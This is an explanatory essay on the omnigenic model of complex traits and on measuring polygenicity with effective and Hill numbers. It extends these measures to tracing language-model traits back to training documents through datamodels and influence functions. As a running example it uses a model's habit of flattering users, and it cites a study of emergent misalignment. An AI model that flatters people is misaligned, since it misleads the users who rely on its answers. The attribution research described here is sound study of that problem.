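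Liu and colleagues call a peripheral gene with coordinated effects of this kind a peripheral master regulator. One likely example is KLF14. A variant near this gene is associated with type 2 diabetes and abnormal blood lipids. The variant changes the activity of KLF14 and, in fat tissue, of 385 other genes elsewhere in the genome. Another example comes from a study of whether people prefer mornings or evenings. The study identified 351 loci, including nearly all the main genes that control the body's daily rhythm. These genes are peripheral by the 2019 definition because they work by switching thousands of other genes on and off.

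A peripheral gene can therefore be one of the strongest signals in an association study and a good target for treatment. PCSK9, an important target for cholesterol drugs, causes cells to break down the LDL receptor. Liu and colleagues classify it as peripheral because it acts on the product of another gene, LDLR, though they admit that it is tempting to call it a core gene.

### One variant, many traits

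Pleiotropy means that one variant affects several traits. If genes form a dense network, pleiotropy should be nearly universal among traits that depend on the same cells, since a variant that disturbs the network will affect the core genes for each trait. Boyle and colleagues call this "network pleiotropy". It can occur even when neither trait influences the other, whereas a variant that raises cholesterol can affect heart disease because cholesterol itself influences the disease.

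Two traits can share thousands of variants and still have a genetic correlation of zero. If their core genes lie in separate parts of the network, a variant that raises one trait is as likely to lower the other as to raise it. Traits are genetically correlated when they share core genes, or when variants that regulate one trait's core genes tend to act on the other's in a consistent direction. This seems to be the case for psychiatric disorders, whose genetic effects overlap considerably.

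Pleiotropy also complicates evolution. If 100,000 variants each changed height by 0.15 mm per copy, raising the frequency of every height-increasing version by half a percentage point would make the average person 15 cm taller. Natural selection could thus change a trait greatly through tiny frequency shifts in many variants, but each shift would also disturb other traits. Boyle and colleagues leave open how much this limits the number of traits that selection can change at once.

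Gene networks may be less uniformly connected than the omnigenic model implies. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects*, a 2026 review, points out that these networks contain modules, which are groups of genes that interact mainly with one another. Modules restrict many effects to particular pathways, so a variant would affect related traits much more than unrelated ones.

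### Objections to the idea of core genes

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) answered a first round of commentaries in *The Omnigenic Model*, four months after their original paper. Nancy Cox and Barbara Franke had remarked that "polygenic" already covers traits that nearly every gene affects. Boyle and his colleagues agreed that it might, but said that people use the word for anything from 20 genes upwards, and that the extreme case deserves its own name.

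Elliot Gershon and Ney Alliey-Rodriguez suggested that a diagnosis such as schizophrenia may combine several distinct diseases, each with simpler genetics. The researchers who proposed the omnigenic model accepted this in part, but doubted that combining a few diseases could produce so many genetic causes unless each disease already involved most of the genome.

Xin He raised a more fundamental possibility, that variants may change the overall state of a cell and so affect disease without going through any particular core genes. The omnigenic model's originators thought this plausible and compatible with their proposal. If disease usually worked this way, many small effects would still pass through a shared intermediate, the cell's state, but there would be no short list of core genes to find.

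In 2018 Naomi Wray and colleagues published a longer critique, *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, questioning the assumption that a disease has a relatively small number of core genes. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* summarises the views of similar critics, who find the model appealing but argue that it underestimates biological complexity and that researchers should not concentrate only on discovering core genes.

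The 2017 response predates Wray's critique, but the formal model of 2019 is compatible with much of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that schizophrenia has a very large number of core genes, none with a large effect. They also describe educational attainment as the product of many aspects of behaviour and health, each presumably with its own core genes.

This flexibility makes the model less useful and harder to test. If a model limits a trait to 20 core genes, researchers can use it to decide where to look, and a thorough search could prove it wrong. If a trait can have thousands, the distinction between core and peripheral genes gives much less guidance, and almost any result is compatible with the model. The model is therefore most useful for traits whose core genes researchers can list in advance, which are also the traits on which they can test it properly.

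### Natural selection as a rival explanation

O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, offered another reason why heritability has so many sources. They suggested that a trait may have relatively few critical genes, but that natural selection keeps harmful variants in those genes rare. This leaves many common variants with small effects elsewhere. They call this process flattening.

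A variant with frequency p and effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance. If half of all chromosomes carry it, it contributes 0.5β². A second variant with ten times the effect would contribute 100 times as much at the same frequency. But if selection keeps the second variant down to one chromosome in 400, the two contribute almost the same amount. In an association study, a critical gene would then look no more important than an incidental one.

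If flattening occurs, it should be strongest among common variants, because variants with large harmful effects can exist at low frequency but rarely become common. O'Connor and colleagues compared common SNPs (carried by at least 5% of chromosomes) with low-frequency SNPs (carried by 0.5–5%). Across 15 traits with enough data, heritability was spread about four times more evenly among the common SNPs. They knew of no explanation for the difference other than selection.

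New mutations should be the most concentrated, because selection has not yet acted on them. The data did not include them, so O'Connor and colleagues used evolutionary models. In one, 5% of genes had effects ten times larger than the rest, and selection acted strongly on those genes. This model reproduced the fourfold difference, and common variants came out about 30 times more evenly distributed than new mutations. Adding a few genes with still larger effects raised that ratio to about 600. In a second model, where no gene had a large effect and selection acted on genes regardless of how much they affected the trait, selection produced almost no flattening.

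The fourfold difference is therefore evidence that critical genes exist, which supports part of the omnigenic model. The figures of 30 and 600 are much less certain because they depend on assumptions about how gene effects vary. According to O'Connor and colleagues, a factor of 30 would imply more than 100 critical genes for a trait, possibly in many different pathways, while a factor of 600 would imply far fewer.

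Flattening and dense networks can both contribute to the spread, and Liu and colleagues accept that selection limits how much the most important genes contribute. The disagreement is about what would happen without selection. On O'Connor's account, most traits would have far fewer important causes, probably by orders of magnitude. If the network is the main reason for the spread, thousands of peripheral genes would still matter.

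Boyle and colleagues expected many of the strongest signals in association studies to point to core genes, but O'Connor and colleagues warn that these signals often may not. O'Connor's group looked at inflammatory bowel disease loci where earlier work had narrowed down the causal variants, and checked whether the nearby genes were ones that people can rarely lose without harm, a sign of strong selection. None of the 8 genes with a causal variant in the coding sequence fit this description, compared with 12 of the 29 near a noncoding causal variant. The sample is small, but it suggests that a variant with an obvious effect on a gene may be common because the gene is not critical.

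### Tests on traits with known biology

Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021), in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, chose three traits for which biologists already knew many of the core genes: blood levels of urate (a waste product that can cause gout), IGF-1 (a protein involved in growth) and the hormone testosterone. They used UK Biobank data from about 318,000 people for urate, 317,000 for IGF-1, and 143,000 women and 146,000 men for testosterone.

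The strongest associations were easy to interpret. The kidneys control urate levels by moving urate between blood and urine, and 8 of the 10 genes that biologists had linked to this transport lay close to a significant variant. The match is slightly less impressive than it seems, because early association studies had helped identify some of those genes. For IGF-1, 10 of the 14 genes in the pathway that controls its release lay close to a significant variant, about 23 times the rate for other genes.

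But these pathways accounted for only a small part of the heritability from common SNPs. One gene, SLC2A9, contributed 20% of the SNP heritability for urate. Apart from that, the core pathways contributed 1% to 11%, and variants all over the genome contributed the rest. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues estimated that 4,000 to 12,000 common variants affect each trait, and considered these numbers conservative. Their method gave about 80,000 for height.

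Urate is especially informative because the variants that affect it seem to act mostly through one organ, the kidneys. Variants in DNA regions active in the kidneys accounted for far more than their share of urate's heritability, and most of the signal in other tissues disappeared once the researchers excluded regions that were also active in the kidneys. A trait can therefore have about 12,000 genetic causes without being a mixture of many unrelated biological processes, which counts against a common explanation of polygenicity.

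Testosterone shows how much the relevant cells matter. The genetic correlation between men's and women's levels was about zero. In women, the strongest associations mostly involved genes that produce or convert the hormone, while in men many also involved a protein that carries testosterone in the blood and the brain signals that control its production.

These results fit the claim that core genes exist and contribute little heritability. The share of 1–11% is below the 30% that the formal model gives for core genes that vary independently. This could mean that real core genes vary together, that selection has removed their strongest variants, or that the researchers' lists were incomplete. The study did not test whether the remaining variants act through the core genes, because adequate data on distant regulation did not exist for the relevant cells.

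### Tests of the network

*Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun, 2025) looked for signs that peripheral genes regulate core genes together, concentrating on ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the large intestine. The study trained a machine-learning system on 379 genes in which mutations cause related single-gene disorders, using association results, gene activity and maps of molecular interactions. It counted those genes and the system's most confident predictions as core genes, 693 in total, and treated 16,117 others as peripheral.

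They then examined other scientists' experiments that raised or lowered the activity of individual genes in human cell lines. About a third of these changes affected the core genes differently from the peripheral ones. Sets of genes taken from association studies, or chosen at random, did not show this pattern. Simulations also suggested that changing two core genes at once often has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, a difference that the additive equations of 2019 leave out.

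The covariance term depends on this coordinated response, but the evidence is indirect. The system picked core genes partly by their activity in particular tissues and their position in the network, and genes chosen this way might well respond alike even if they had no special role in the disease. The study also did not estimate how much heritability passes through this coordinated regulation.

*Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025), from Pritchard's group, tests the model more closely. The group used Perturb-seq, a method that reduces the activity of one gene in each of many cells and then measures how the activity of all the other genes changes. The only published genome-wide data came from a leukaemia cell line that resembles the precursors of red blood cells, so they studied red-cell traits, mainly the average amount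 of haemoglobin in a cell. To measure each gene's effect in people, they used data from more than 450,000 UK Biobank participants, some of whom carry rare variants that disable one copy of a gene.

HBA1, which codes for part of haemoglobin, is an obvious core gene for this trait. If the omnigenic model is right, genes that increase HBA1's activity in the laboratory should increase haemoglobin in people, and genes that reduce it should reduce haemoglobin. Across 9,498 genes, the effect on HBA1 was significantly correlated with the effect on haemoglobin. Of the ten genes with the largest effects on haemoglobin in people, seven had a detectable effect on HBA1, all in the predicted direction.

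Ota and colleagues then grouped genes into sets whose activity rises and falls together, and built a map linking regulators to these sets and the sets to the trait. The map predicted the direction of effect correctly for 43 of 59 leading genes, significantly more than chance. It also identified a likely master regulator, SUPT5H, which promotes haemoglobin production and suppresses two other processes that reduce haemoglobin per cell. All three effects push the trait in the same direction, which would explain why disabling one copy of SUPT5H has one of the largest effects of any gene.

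One result doesn't fit a simple chain from peripheral genes to core genes to the trait. Genes that regulate autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts, strongly affected haemoglobin, but genes whose activity shows that autophagy is under way had no effect on average. Their activity apparently indicates autophagy without causing it, so a signal shared by many causes and a trait is not necessarily a step through which those causes affect the trait.

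The support was also weaker for common variants, which account for most of the heritability the model has to explain. Among the 200 strongest regulators of HBA1, the odds of a significant effect from disabling variants were about six times higher than usual, while the odds of a nearby common association were about twice as high. The experiment shows that distant regulation can carry effects to a core gene, but it does not measure how much of the heritability arises this way.

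Other screens give mixed evidence on how densely genes are connected. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network* used data from the same leukaemia line and concluded that changes to most genes have broad downstream effects. However, it covered only 788 genes and cautions that the connections in a cancer cell line may differ from those in healthy blood. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, published in 2026, used healthy human immune cells and found 96,762 significant effects from reducing the activity of 7,300 genes. That is about 13 affected genes for each gene whose activity was reduced, or roughly one in 600 of the pairs tested. The omnigenic model requires many more connections than this, though most could be too weak for such an experiment to detect.

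### Why polygenic scores transfer poorly between populations

Polygenic scores from studies of Europeans, including those for height, predict less accurately in people of other ancestries. *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* lists six possible reasons, including chance changes in how common each variant is, natural selection, differences in environment, and errors in the original estimates. Linkage disequilibrium also differs between populations, so a SNP that reliably accompanies a causal variant in one population may not in another.

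In 2021 the geneticist Ian Mathieson argued that the omnigenic model could account for part of the accuracy that polygenic scores lose when applied to other populations. *Generalizability of GWA-Identified Genetic Risk Variants for Metabolic Traits to Populations* describes an explanation of this kind, in which core genes contribute little to the difference between populations, while the effects of peripheral variants pass through a network that responds to the environment. The paper applies the idea to the Arabian Peninsula, where the climate and the rapid change in lifestyle since the discovery of oil might alter how genes affect metabolic traits.

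The formula for a variant's total effect shows why the effects of peripheral variants would change more easily. Suppose a distant variant raises a trait by 0.03 units through one core gene and lowers it by 0.02 through another, for a total of 0.01. If a different diet reduces the first effect to 0.02, the total falls to zero, although both core genes still affect the trait as before. A local variant with an effect of 0.30 would lose only about 3% from a change of the same size. A polygenic score adds up thousands of distant effects, so many of its weights could be wrong in a new population even if the core genes affected the trait in the same way.

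Some evidence suggests that the step from gene activity to trait transfers better between populations than the step from variant to trait. *Polygenic transcriptome risk scores (PTRS) can improve portability of polygenic risk scores* describes scores that first predict the activity of a person's genes from DNA and then predict the trait from that activity. These scores kept significantly more of their accuracy in people of African ancestry than ordinary polygenic scores did. This fits Mathieson's argument, but combining several variants into one prediction for each gene may also make a score less sensitive to differences in linkage disequilibrium. A more direct test would compare how much the effects of causal variants change between populations for variants near core genes and for variants elsewhere.

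## How can one measure how widely a trait's causes are spread?

One estimate puts the number of variants that affect height at about 80,000 and another at more than 100,000, while the largest study so far detected 12,111 SNPs. Height appears to have many causes by any of these counts, but the counts are hard to compare with one another, let alone with a number of training documents. A count gives equal weight to a variant that adds a millimetre and one that adds a thousandth of a millimetre. It also depends on how small an effect researchers can detect.

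### Why counting causes misleads

O'Connor and colleagues illustrate the problem of unequal effects by comparing schizophrenia with a severe developmental disorder that results mainly from mutations in one or a few genes. Thousands of common variants also affect the developmental disorder, though together they account for less than 10% of its variance. The number of variants with some effect could therefore be about the same for both conditions, even though no variant dominates schizophrenia the way a few genes dominate the developmental disorder.

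They also showed that the count depends on the size of the study. They simulated a trait with 400 variants of large effect and 9,600 of small effect, then applied a standard counting method to simulated studies of 5,000 to 625,000 people. When the large and small effects differed greatly, the count was wrong and changed with the number of participants. Counts from real data are also unreliable. Two earlier research groups had counted the variants behind some of the same traits, and their counts had a correlation of only 0.20, largely because they differed on intelligence and depression.

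Some geneticists count only as many variants as they need to reach a fixed share of the heritability. *Shared genetic variants across substance use disorders implicate common neurobiological pathways* uses 90%, which keeps variants with infinitesimal effects out of the count. But 90% is arbitrary, and the count doesn't measure how unequal the counted variants' effects are.

A simple count would be even less useful for language models. Nearly every training document changes the weights a little, so the number of documents with some influence on flattery, or on any other trait, is probably close to the size of the training set.

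### The effective number

O'Connor and colleagues replaced the count with an effective number, which is how many equally important causes would be as concentrated as the unequal causes actually found. Their formula is:

effective number = 3M / κ, where κ = (average of β⁴) / (average of β²)²

Here M is the number of SNPs under study, and β is a SNP's effect, scaled so that β² equals the heritability the SNP accounts for. The ratio κ is the kurtosis of the effects, which is high when a few are much larger than the rest.

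The 3 is there because a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. O'Connor and colleagues treat each SNP's effect as a random draw from a bell curve, so if all M SNPs share the same curve, the formula gives M. The 3 does not belong in the formula when the causes have fixed, known shares. Ten equal causes have a kurtosis of 1, for example, so the formula would count them as thirty. Without the 3, it simplifies to:

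effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ is the first cause's share of the total, and so on.

In one example, four SNPs each account for a sixth of the heritability and 96 minor ones together account for the remaining third. The four large shares contribute 4 × (1/6)² = 1/9 to the sum of squared shares, and the minor ones contribute very little. The effective number of SNPs, which is the reciprocal of this sum, is therefore about 9, although 100 SNPs affect the trait.

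O'Connor and colleagues estimated the effective number of common variants for 33 human traits, including these:

| Trait | Effective number of common variants |
|---|---|
| Number of children | 32,000 |
| Schizophrenia | 14,000 |
| Body mass index | 6,000 |
| Height | 3,600 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 700 |
| Sunburn | 100 |
| Red hair | 10 |

The figure for height is far below the counts of 80,000 and more, partly because the effects are unequal. The method also treats SNPs that almost always occur together as a single SNP, so even a trait affected by every common variant would score only about 49,000.

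The effective number also limits how much of a trait a study can trace to particular variants. If SNPs account for a fraction h² of a trait's variance, the SNPs that reach significance in a study of N people can account for at most a fraction N × h² / (30 × effective number) of the heritability. With 100,000 people and h² = 0.5, the limit is 83% for an effective number of 2,000 and 17% for 10,000.

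### Hill numbers

Squaring the shares is only one way to give large causes more weight. Luke O'Connor and Guy Sella proposed a general definition of polygenicity in *Principled measures and estimates of trait polygenicity* (2026) and examined four measures that satisfy it. Morrison (2026), in *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity*, then showed that all four belong to a family that ecologists already used to measure the diversity of species. The formula for these Hill numbers is:

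N_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q can be zero or any positive number, and a higher q gives more weight to the largest causes. At q = 0, every cause adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the number of causes. At q = 2, the formula becomes the sum-of-squares version above. The formula is undefined at q = 1 because the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

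Suppose that 10,000 documents contribute to a model's habit of flattery. Four of them carry one sixth of the influence each, and the other 9,996 share the remaining third equally, so each of those carries 1/29,988. The effective number of documents (the Hill number of order q) is 10,000 at q = 0. At q = 1, it is the exponential of the entropy, which is (2/3) × ln 6 + (1/3) × ln 29,988, or about 4.63, so the effective number is roughly 103. At q = 2, it is about 9.

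The table compares these documents with three cases that Morrison worked out for 10,000 genetic variants.

| How 10,000 causes share the total | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 with 0.05% each, 7,800 with 0.01%, 2,000 with 0.006% | 10,000 | 9,051 | 7,396 | 2,000 |
| Four with one sixth each, the rest sharing a third | 10,000 | 103 | 9 | 6 |
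| One with 99%, the rest sharing 1% | 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Whether flattery has few or many sources in this example depends on the weighting, and the right weighting depends on what the developer wants to do. If the documents' effects add up, deleting four documents removes two thirds of the habit. The figure of 9 is the most useful one for a developer who would be satisfied with that. Removing 90% of the habit would mean deleting about 7,000 documents, and the figure of 10,000 is a much better guide for that purpose.

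Reporting only one order is also risky. Nine documents with equal shares have an effective number of 9 at q = 2, as do the 10,000 documents above, but deleting those nine would remove the habit completely. At q = 1 the nine documents still have an effective number of 9, while the 10,000 have 103, so a second order reveals the difference. Morrison suggests plotting the effective number against q to give a "polygenicity profile". Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) recommends using all the orders, partly because researchers could otherwise pick whichever measure suits them.

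Hill numbers also satisfy what ecologists call the replication principle. For example, if two separate sets of variants each supply half of a trait's genetic variance and each has an effective number of 100, the whole trait has an effective number of 200. Entropy itself doesn't satisfy the principle, since combining the two sets would raise it only from 4.6 to 5.3. Leinster proved that Hill numbers are the only diversity measures that satisfy the replication principle along with five other conditions.

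### The gap among human traits

O'Connor and Sella estimated polygenicity for 36 human traits and found few that fell between nearly Mendelian traits, which depend almost entirely on one gene, and highly polygenic ones. The 2019 estimates show a similar gap, with only sunburn between red hair (an effective number of about 10) and age at menopause (about 350). O'Connor and Sella discuss evolutionary and cellular processes that might explain the gap. One candidate is the flattening by natural selection that O'Connor had proposed earlier.

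If model traits showed a similar gap, deleting the few most influential documents would either remove most of a trait or barely change it. One experiment would then show developers whether a longer search for individual documents was worthwhile. Nobody seems to have surveyed model traits in this way.

Researchers surveying how widely the causes of different traits are spread would have to choose the traits before knowing anything about their sources. Published cases in which someone traced a trait to a small dataset are probably a biased sample, because tracing a trait with thousands of weak sources is less likely to produce a clear result.

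The survey would also need a fixed unit of training data because, by the replication principle, splitting every document into ten equally influential pieces multiplies every Hill number by ten. Existing studies use different units. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scored individual sentences, while *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used passages of 512 tokens.

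Measuring each document's effect by retraining would take a huge amount of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 training examples one at a time from the data for a small model, GPT-2, and repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out chance differences between runs, which took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. The same procedure for 10,000 documents would take about 500,000 runs. Researchers could test 36 traits on the same trained models without repeating the runs for each trait, but the errors would then be correlated across traits, since an unusual training run affects all the measurements made on it. In practice, a survey would have to estimate most influences without retraining and use retraining only to check a sample of them.

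Measuring the spread in one model might not be enough either. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared influence scores from two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 36 prompts that both had answered. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.02. But among the 500 highest-scoring documents for a question, scores fell with rank at similar rates in both models. The spread of influence may therefore be more consistent across models than the list of influential documents, although similar noise in both sets of scores could produce the same pattern.

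### Positive and negative influence

The shares in a Hill number must be non-negative and add up to 1. Shares of heritability always meet this condition because they depend on squared effects, so a variant that lowers a trait counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. Influence scores can fail to meet it because some are negative, such as the score for flattery of a document that makes a model less inclined to flatter.

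One option is to discard the negative scores and divide each positive score by the sum of the positive scores. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* does this for a model with 22 billion parameters. The top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the prompt.

Even if those percentages are accurate, they don't narrow down the effective number much. In a scan of a million passages where the top 1% hold 12% of the influence, the effective number at q = 2 could be anywhere from about 80, if a single passage holds most of that 12%, to about 450,000, if the whole top 1% share it equally. When the top 1% hold 52%, the range is about 4 to 37,000.

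Discarding negative scores can also hide concentration. Suppose that four documents each raise a flattery score by 25 points, while a million others each change it by 0.001 points, half upwards and half downwards. The small changes cancel, so the four documents account for the whole increase of 100 points. But the small positive changes add up to 500 points, so once the negative scores are discarded, the four documents account for only a sixth of the remaining influence. The effective number at q = 1 is then about 111,000. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* acknowledges this problem but offers no good way to correct it.

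Squaring the scores, as geneticists do with effects, avoids the problem in this example and gives an effective number of about 4. But squaring changes what the number means. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, each of the four main documents had about 5,000 times the influence of a minor one, so each had about 25 million times the squared influence. Using squared shares lowers the effective number at q = 1 from 103 to about 4.

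Squared shares describe how much each document would contribute to differences between models trained on random selections of the data. These differences are the closest equivalent to genetic variance in a population, so a comparison with the figure of 3,600 for height should use squared shares. A developer who wants to know how much of a trait would disappear after deleting some documents needs the unsquared influences, including the negative ones.

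The shares also depend on whether the order of the training data is fixed. *Position* (2026) points out that data has more influence when it comes later in training. Estimates for a single run will therefore give larger shares to documents that happened to come late, while averaging over many runs with reshuffled data removes this advantage. The same training set can thus have a lower effective number for one finished model than for the average over many runs.

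### Near-duplicates

Web data contains many copies and slight rewordings of the same text, which can make influence estimates too high or too low. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes two near-duplicates that each look highly influential, although adding both to the training data has roughly the same effect as adding one. Summing their scores counts the same influence twice. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains that when researchers measure influence by retraining with and without a document, the document's score may shrink because its near-duplicates remain in the data.

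Ordinary Hill numbers treat all causes as completely distinct, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) addresses with measures that take similarity into account. Genetics has a similar solution, because O'Connor and colleagues had to deal with SNPs that people tend to inherit together. In terms of shares, their more general formula is:

effective number = 1 / (sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × rᵢⱼ² over all pairs i and j)

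Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between causes i and j, and the sum includes each cause paired with itself. If all the causes are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for q = 2. Suppose we replace each of the four main documents in the earlier example with ten identical copies that split its influence equally. The ordinary effective number rises from 9 to 90, while the corrected one stays at 9.

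Geneticists can calculate r from the DNA of many people. Documents have no equally obvious measure. Similar wording is easy to measure, but two texts with different wording may teach a model the same thing. Researchers could instead compare how each document changes the model's weights, though the result would depend on the model.

### Noise

Random errors usually make influence look more widely spread than it is, because they give non-zero scores to documents that have no effect. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error: retraining on the same data produces somewhat different models, and attribution methods themselves involve random steps. The errors can be considerable even in simple cases. *f-INE* (2025) reports inconsistent influence scores for a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits under two set-ups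 that differed only in the order of two examples.

Small errors add up when there are many documents. Suppose four of 10,000 documents each have an influence of 1 and the rest have none, but every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Together, the errors make up half of the total squared influence. The effective number should be 4 at every order, but it is about 280 for q = 1 and 16 for q = 2. Averaging the scores over 100 independent runs would reduce the errors to a tenth of their size and lower the two results to about 4.5 and 4.1.

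Researchers could also test each score against the variation expected from training randomness alone, roughly as *f-INE* does. This would filter out much of the noise, but counting the documents that pass would bring back the problem of a detection threshold. O'Connor and colleagues avoid a threshold by subtracting the amount that noise is expected to add. If the errors have variance s², a squared estimate is too large by s² on average, and the fourth power is too large by 6β²s² + 3s⁴. For SNPs, the size of the association study determines s², but for documents researchers would have to estimate it from repeated training runs.

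This correction assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for influence scores. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, influence looked most concentrated for a question about the slope of a line through two points. The highest-scoring document for that question was a web page about a lunar eclipse seen from Kiribati in 1946, and the researchers suspected noise. A single such error can make influence look more concentrated than it is, especially at high values of q.

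Reading the top documents can expose some of these errors, but a document that looks irrelevant may still have contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction, then checked which sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction.

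## How far does tracing a trait to documents resemble a genetic association study?

Calculating an effective number of documents requires estimating each document's effect. Geneticists estimate the effects of variants by comparing many people whose genomes differ. The closest counterpart for training data is the datamodel, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022). It estimates the effects of training examples by comparing many models whose training sets differ.

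### Regressing behaviour on training examples

Ilyas and colleagues studied image classifiers, which are much quicker to train than language models. Their main training set, CIFAR-10, contains 50,000 labelled pictures. They trained a network on a random half of the pictures and recorded its margin on a particular test picture, meaning its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label. They did this 300,000 times with a new random half each time. One network took 17 seconds to train on a single graphics processor, so the whole collection took about 59 processor-days. They then fitted a linear equation:

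margin = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + remainder

Here x₁ indicates whether the training set included the first picture, and θ₁ is the average change in the margin associated with including it. *Heritability estimation using genetic similarity representation* (2026) gives the usual genetic model as y = Xβ + ε, which is the same equation in matrix notation. The table compares the datamodel with the largest association study of height.

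| | Height study | Datamodel |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 5.4 million people | 300,000 networks |
| Possible causes | 1.4 million SNPs | 50,000 training pictures |
| Value of x | 0, 1 or 2 copies | 0 (left out) or 1 (included) |
| Outcome | Height | Margin on one test picture |
| Estimated effect | β, the change per copy | θ, the change on inclusion |
| Sum of estimated effects | Polygenic score | Predicted margin |
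| Remainder | Environment, chance, interactions | Random seed, interactions |

The random seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data.

A datamodel is a randomised experiment, whereas most genetic association studies only observe existing variation. Researchers choose a datamodel's training pictures at random, so the presence of one picture carries almost no information about the presence of another. Datamodels therefore have no counterpart to linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between neighbouring variants, or to the differences in ancestry that can bias an association study.

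*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that if each example enters the training set independently at random, the best-fitting weight θ for an example equals its average influence over random choices of all the other examples. This would not hold for a comparison of existing commercial models, because pages from one website probably tend to enter or leave a company's training data together, which is a form of linkage disequilibrium.

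The datamodels predicted margins on new random halves with a correlation above 0.99, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers averaged the margins of 100 networks trained on each half, which is rather like predicting the average height of 100 clones. The correlation also pools many test pictures, some of which are easy whatever the training set. Still, plots for three individual pictures also showed a strong linear relationship.

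Ilyas and colleagues also had to penalise large weights in the equation to stop it from fitting noise. Without the penalty, an equation fitted to 300,000 networks predicted less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 networks with it. Saunshi and colleagues showed that this kind of penalty sets small weights to exactly zero, so counting the non-zero weights in a datamodel does not give the number of influential examples.

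The same procedure would be too expensive to apply to a language model's pretraining data. If six billion documents contributed equally, detecting each one's effect would require training at least 240 billion models, according to the rule used to calculate how many people an association study needs.

### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid this cost by calculating effects from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique long before language models existed. For a small increase in the weight of one training example, the formula is:

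influence = −(behaviour gradient) × H⁻¹ × (example gradient)

The behaviour gradient lists, for each of the model's weights, how much the behaviour would change if that weight increased slightly. The example gradient does the same for the model's loss on the training example, which measures how badly the model predicts that example. H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Where curvature is high, moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, so adding one more example moves them very little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.

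For example, suppose a model has a single weight, the curvature of the training loss is 2, and the loss on a new example falls by 3 for each unit increase in the weight. If the example enters training with a small importance ε, the weight settles 3ε/2 = 1.5ε higher. If a flattery score rises by 4 for each unit increase in the weight, the score rises by 6ε. In a training set of a million examples, ε is one millionth, so the example adds 0.000006 to the score. If the curvature were 200, the example would add a hundredth of that.

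According to *Concept Influence* (2026), the behaviour can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. A model's loss on a given text qualifies, but a trait such as flattery is usually measured by having another model rate finished responses, and that rating has no gradient. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues worked around this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment. They sampled ten responses to each of 44 questions and had a second model rate them from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the question's average rating from each response's rating and weighted that response's gradient by the result. Aligned and misaligned responses therefore count in opposite directions, and anything that all the responses share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

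The Hessian is the main practical obstacle. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses a much smaller approximation. It ignores curvature between layers and assumes that, within each layer, the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. Two small tables can then replace each layer's part of the Hessian. One records how the inputs vary together, and the other records how the output gradients vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. EK-FAC then uses the two tables to find a set of directions in which the weights can move, and measures the curvature along each direction from data, which corrects part of the error that the independence assumption introduces.

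Researchers multiply the behaviour gradient by the inverse Hessian once for each behaviour. Each document then requires only its own gradient and a simple multiplication. But appliedAI, a German AI institute, points out that calculating a separate gradient for every document takes more compute than training the model did.

An association study needs a population because nobody can calculate how tall one person would have been with a different letter of DNA. Geneticists can only compare people who already differ. Researchers studying a neural network have the weights, the training data and the exact rule by which each example changes the weights, so they can calculate the effect of a small change directly. To do the same for height, geneticists would need a complete set of equations for human development.

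The classical derivation of influence functions assumes that training has found the one best set of weights, but large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* therefore interprets the formula more modestly, as an approximation of what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one example better while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to where they were. This approximation gives little information about a document that mattered early in training because it helped the model form a new ability.

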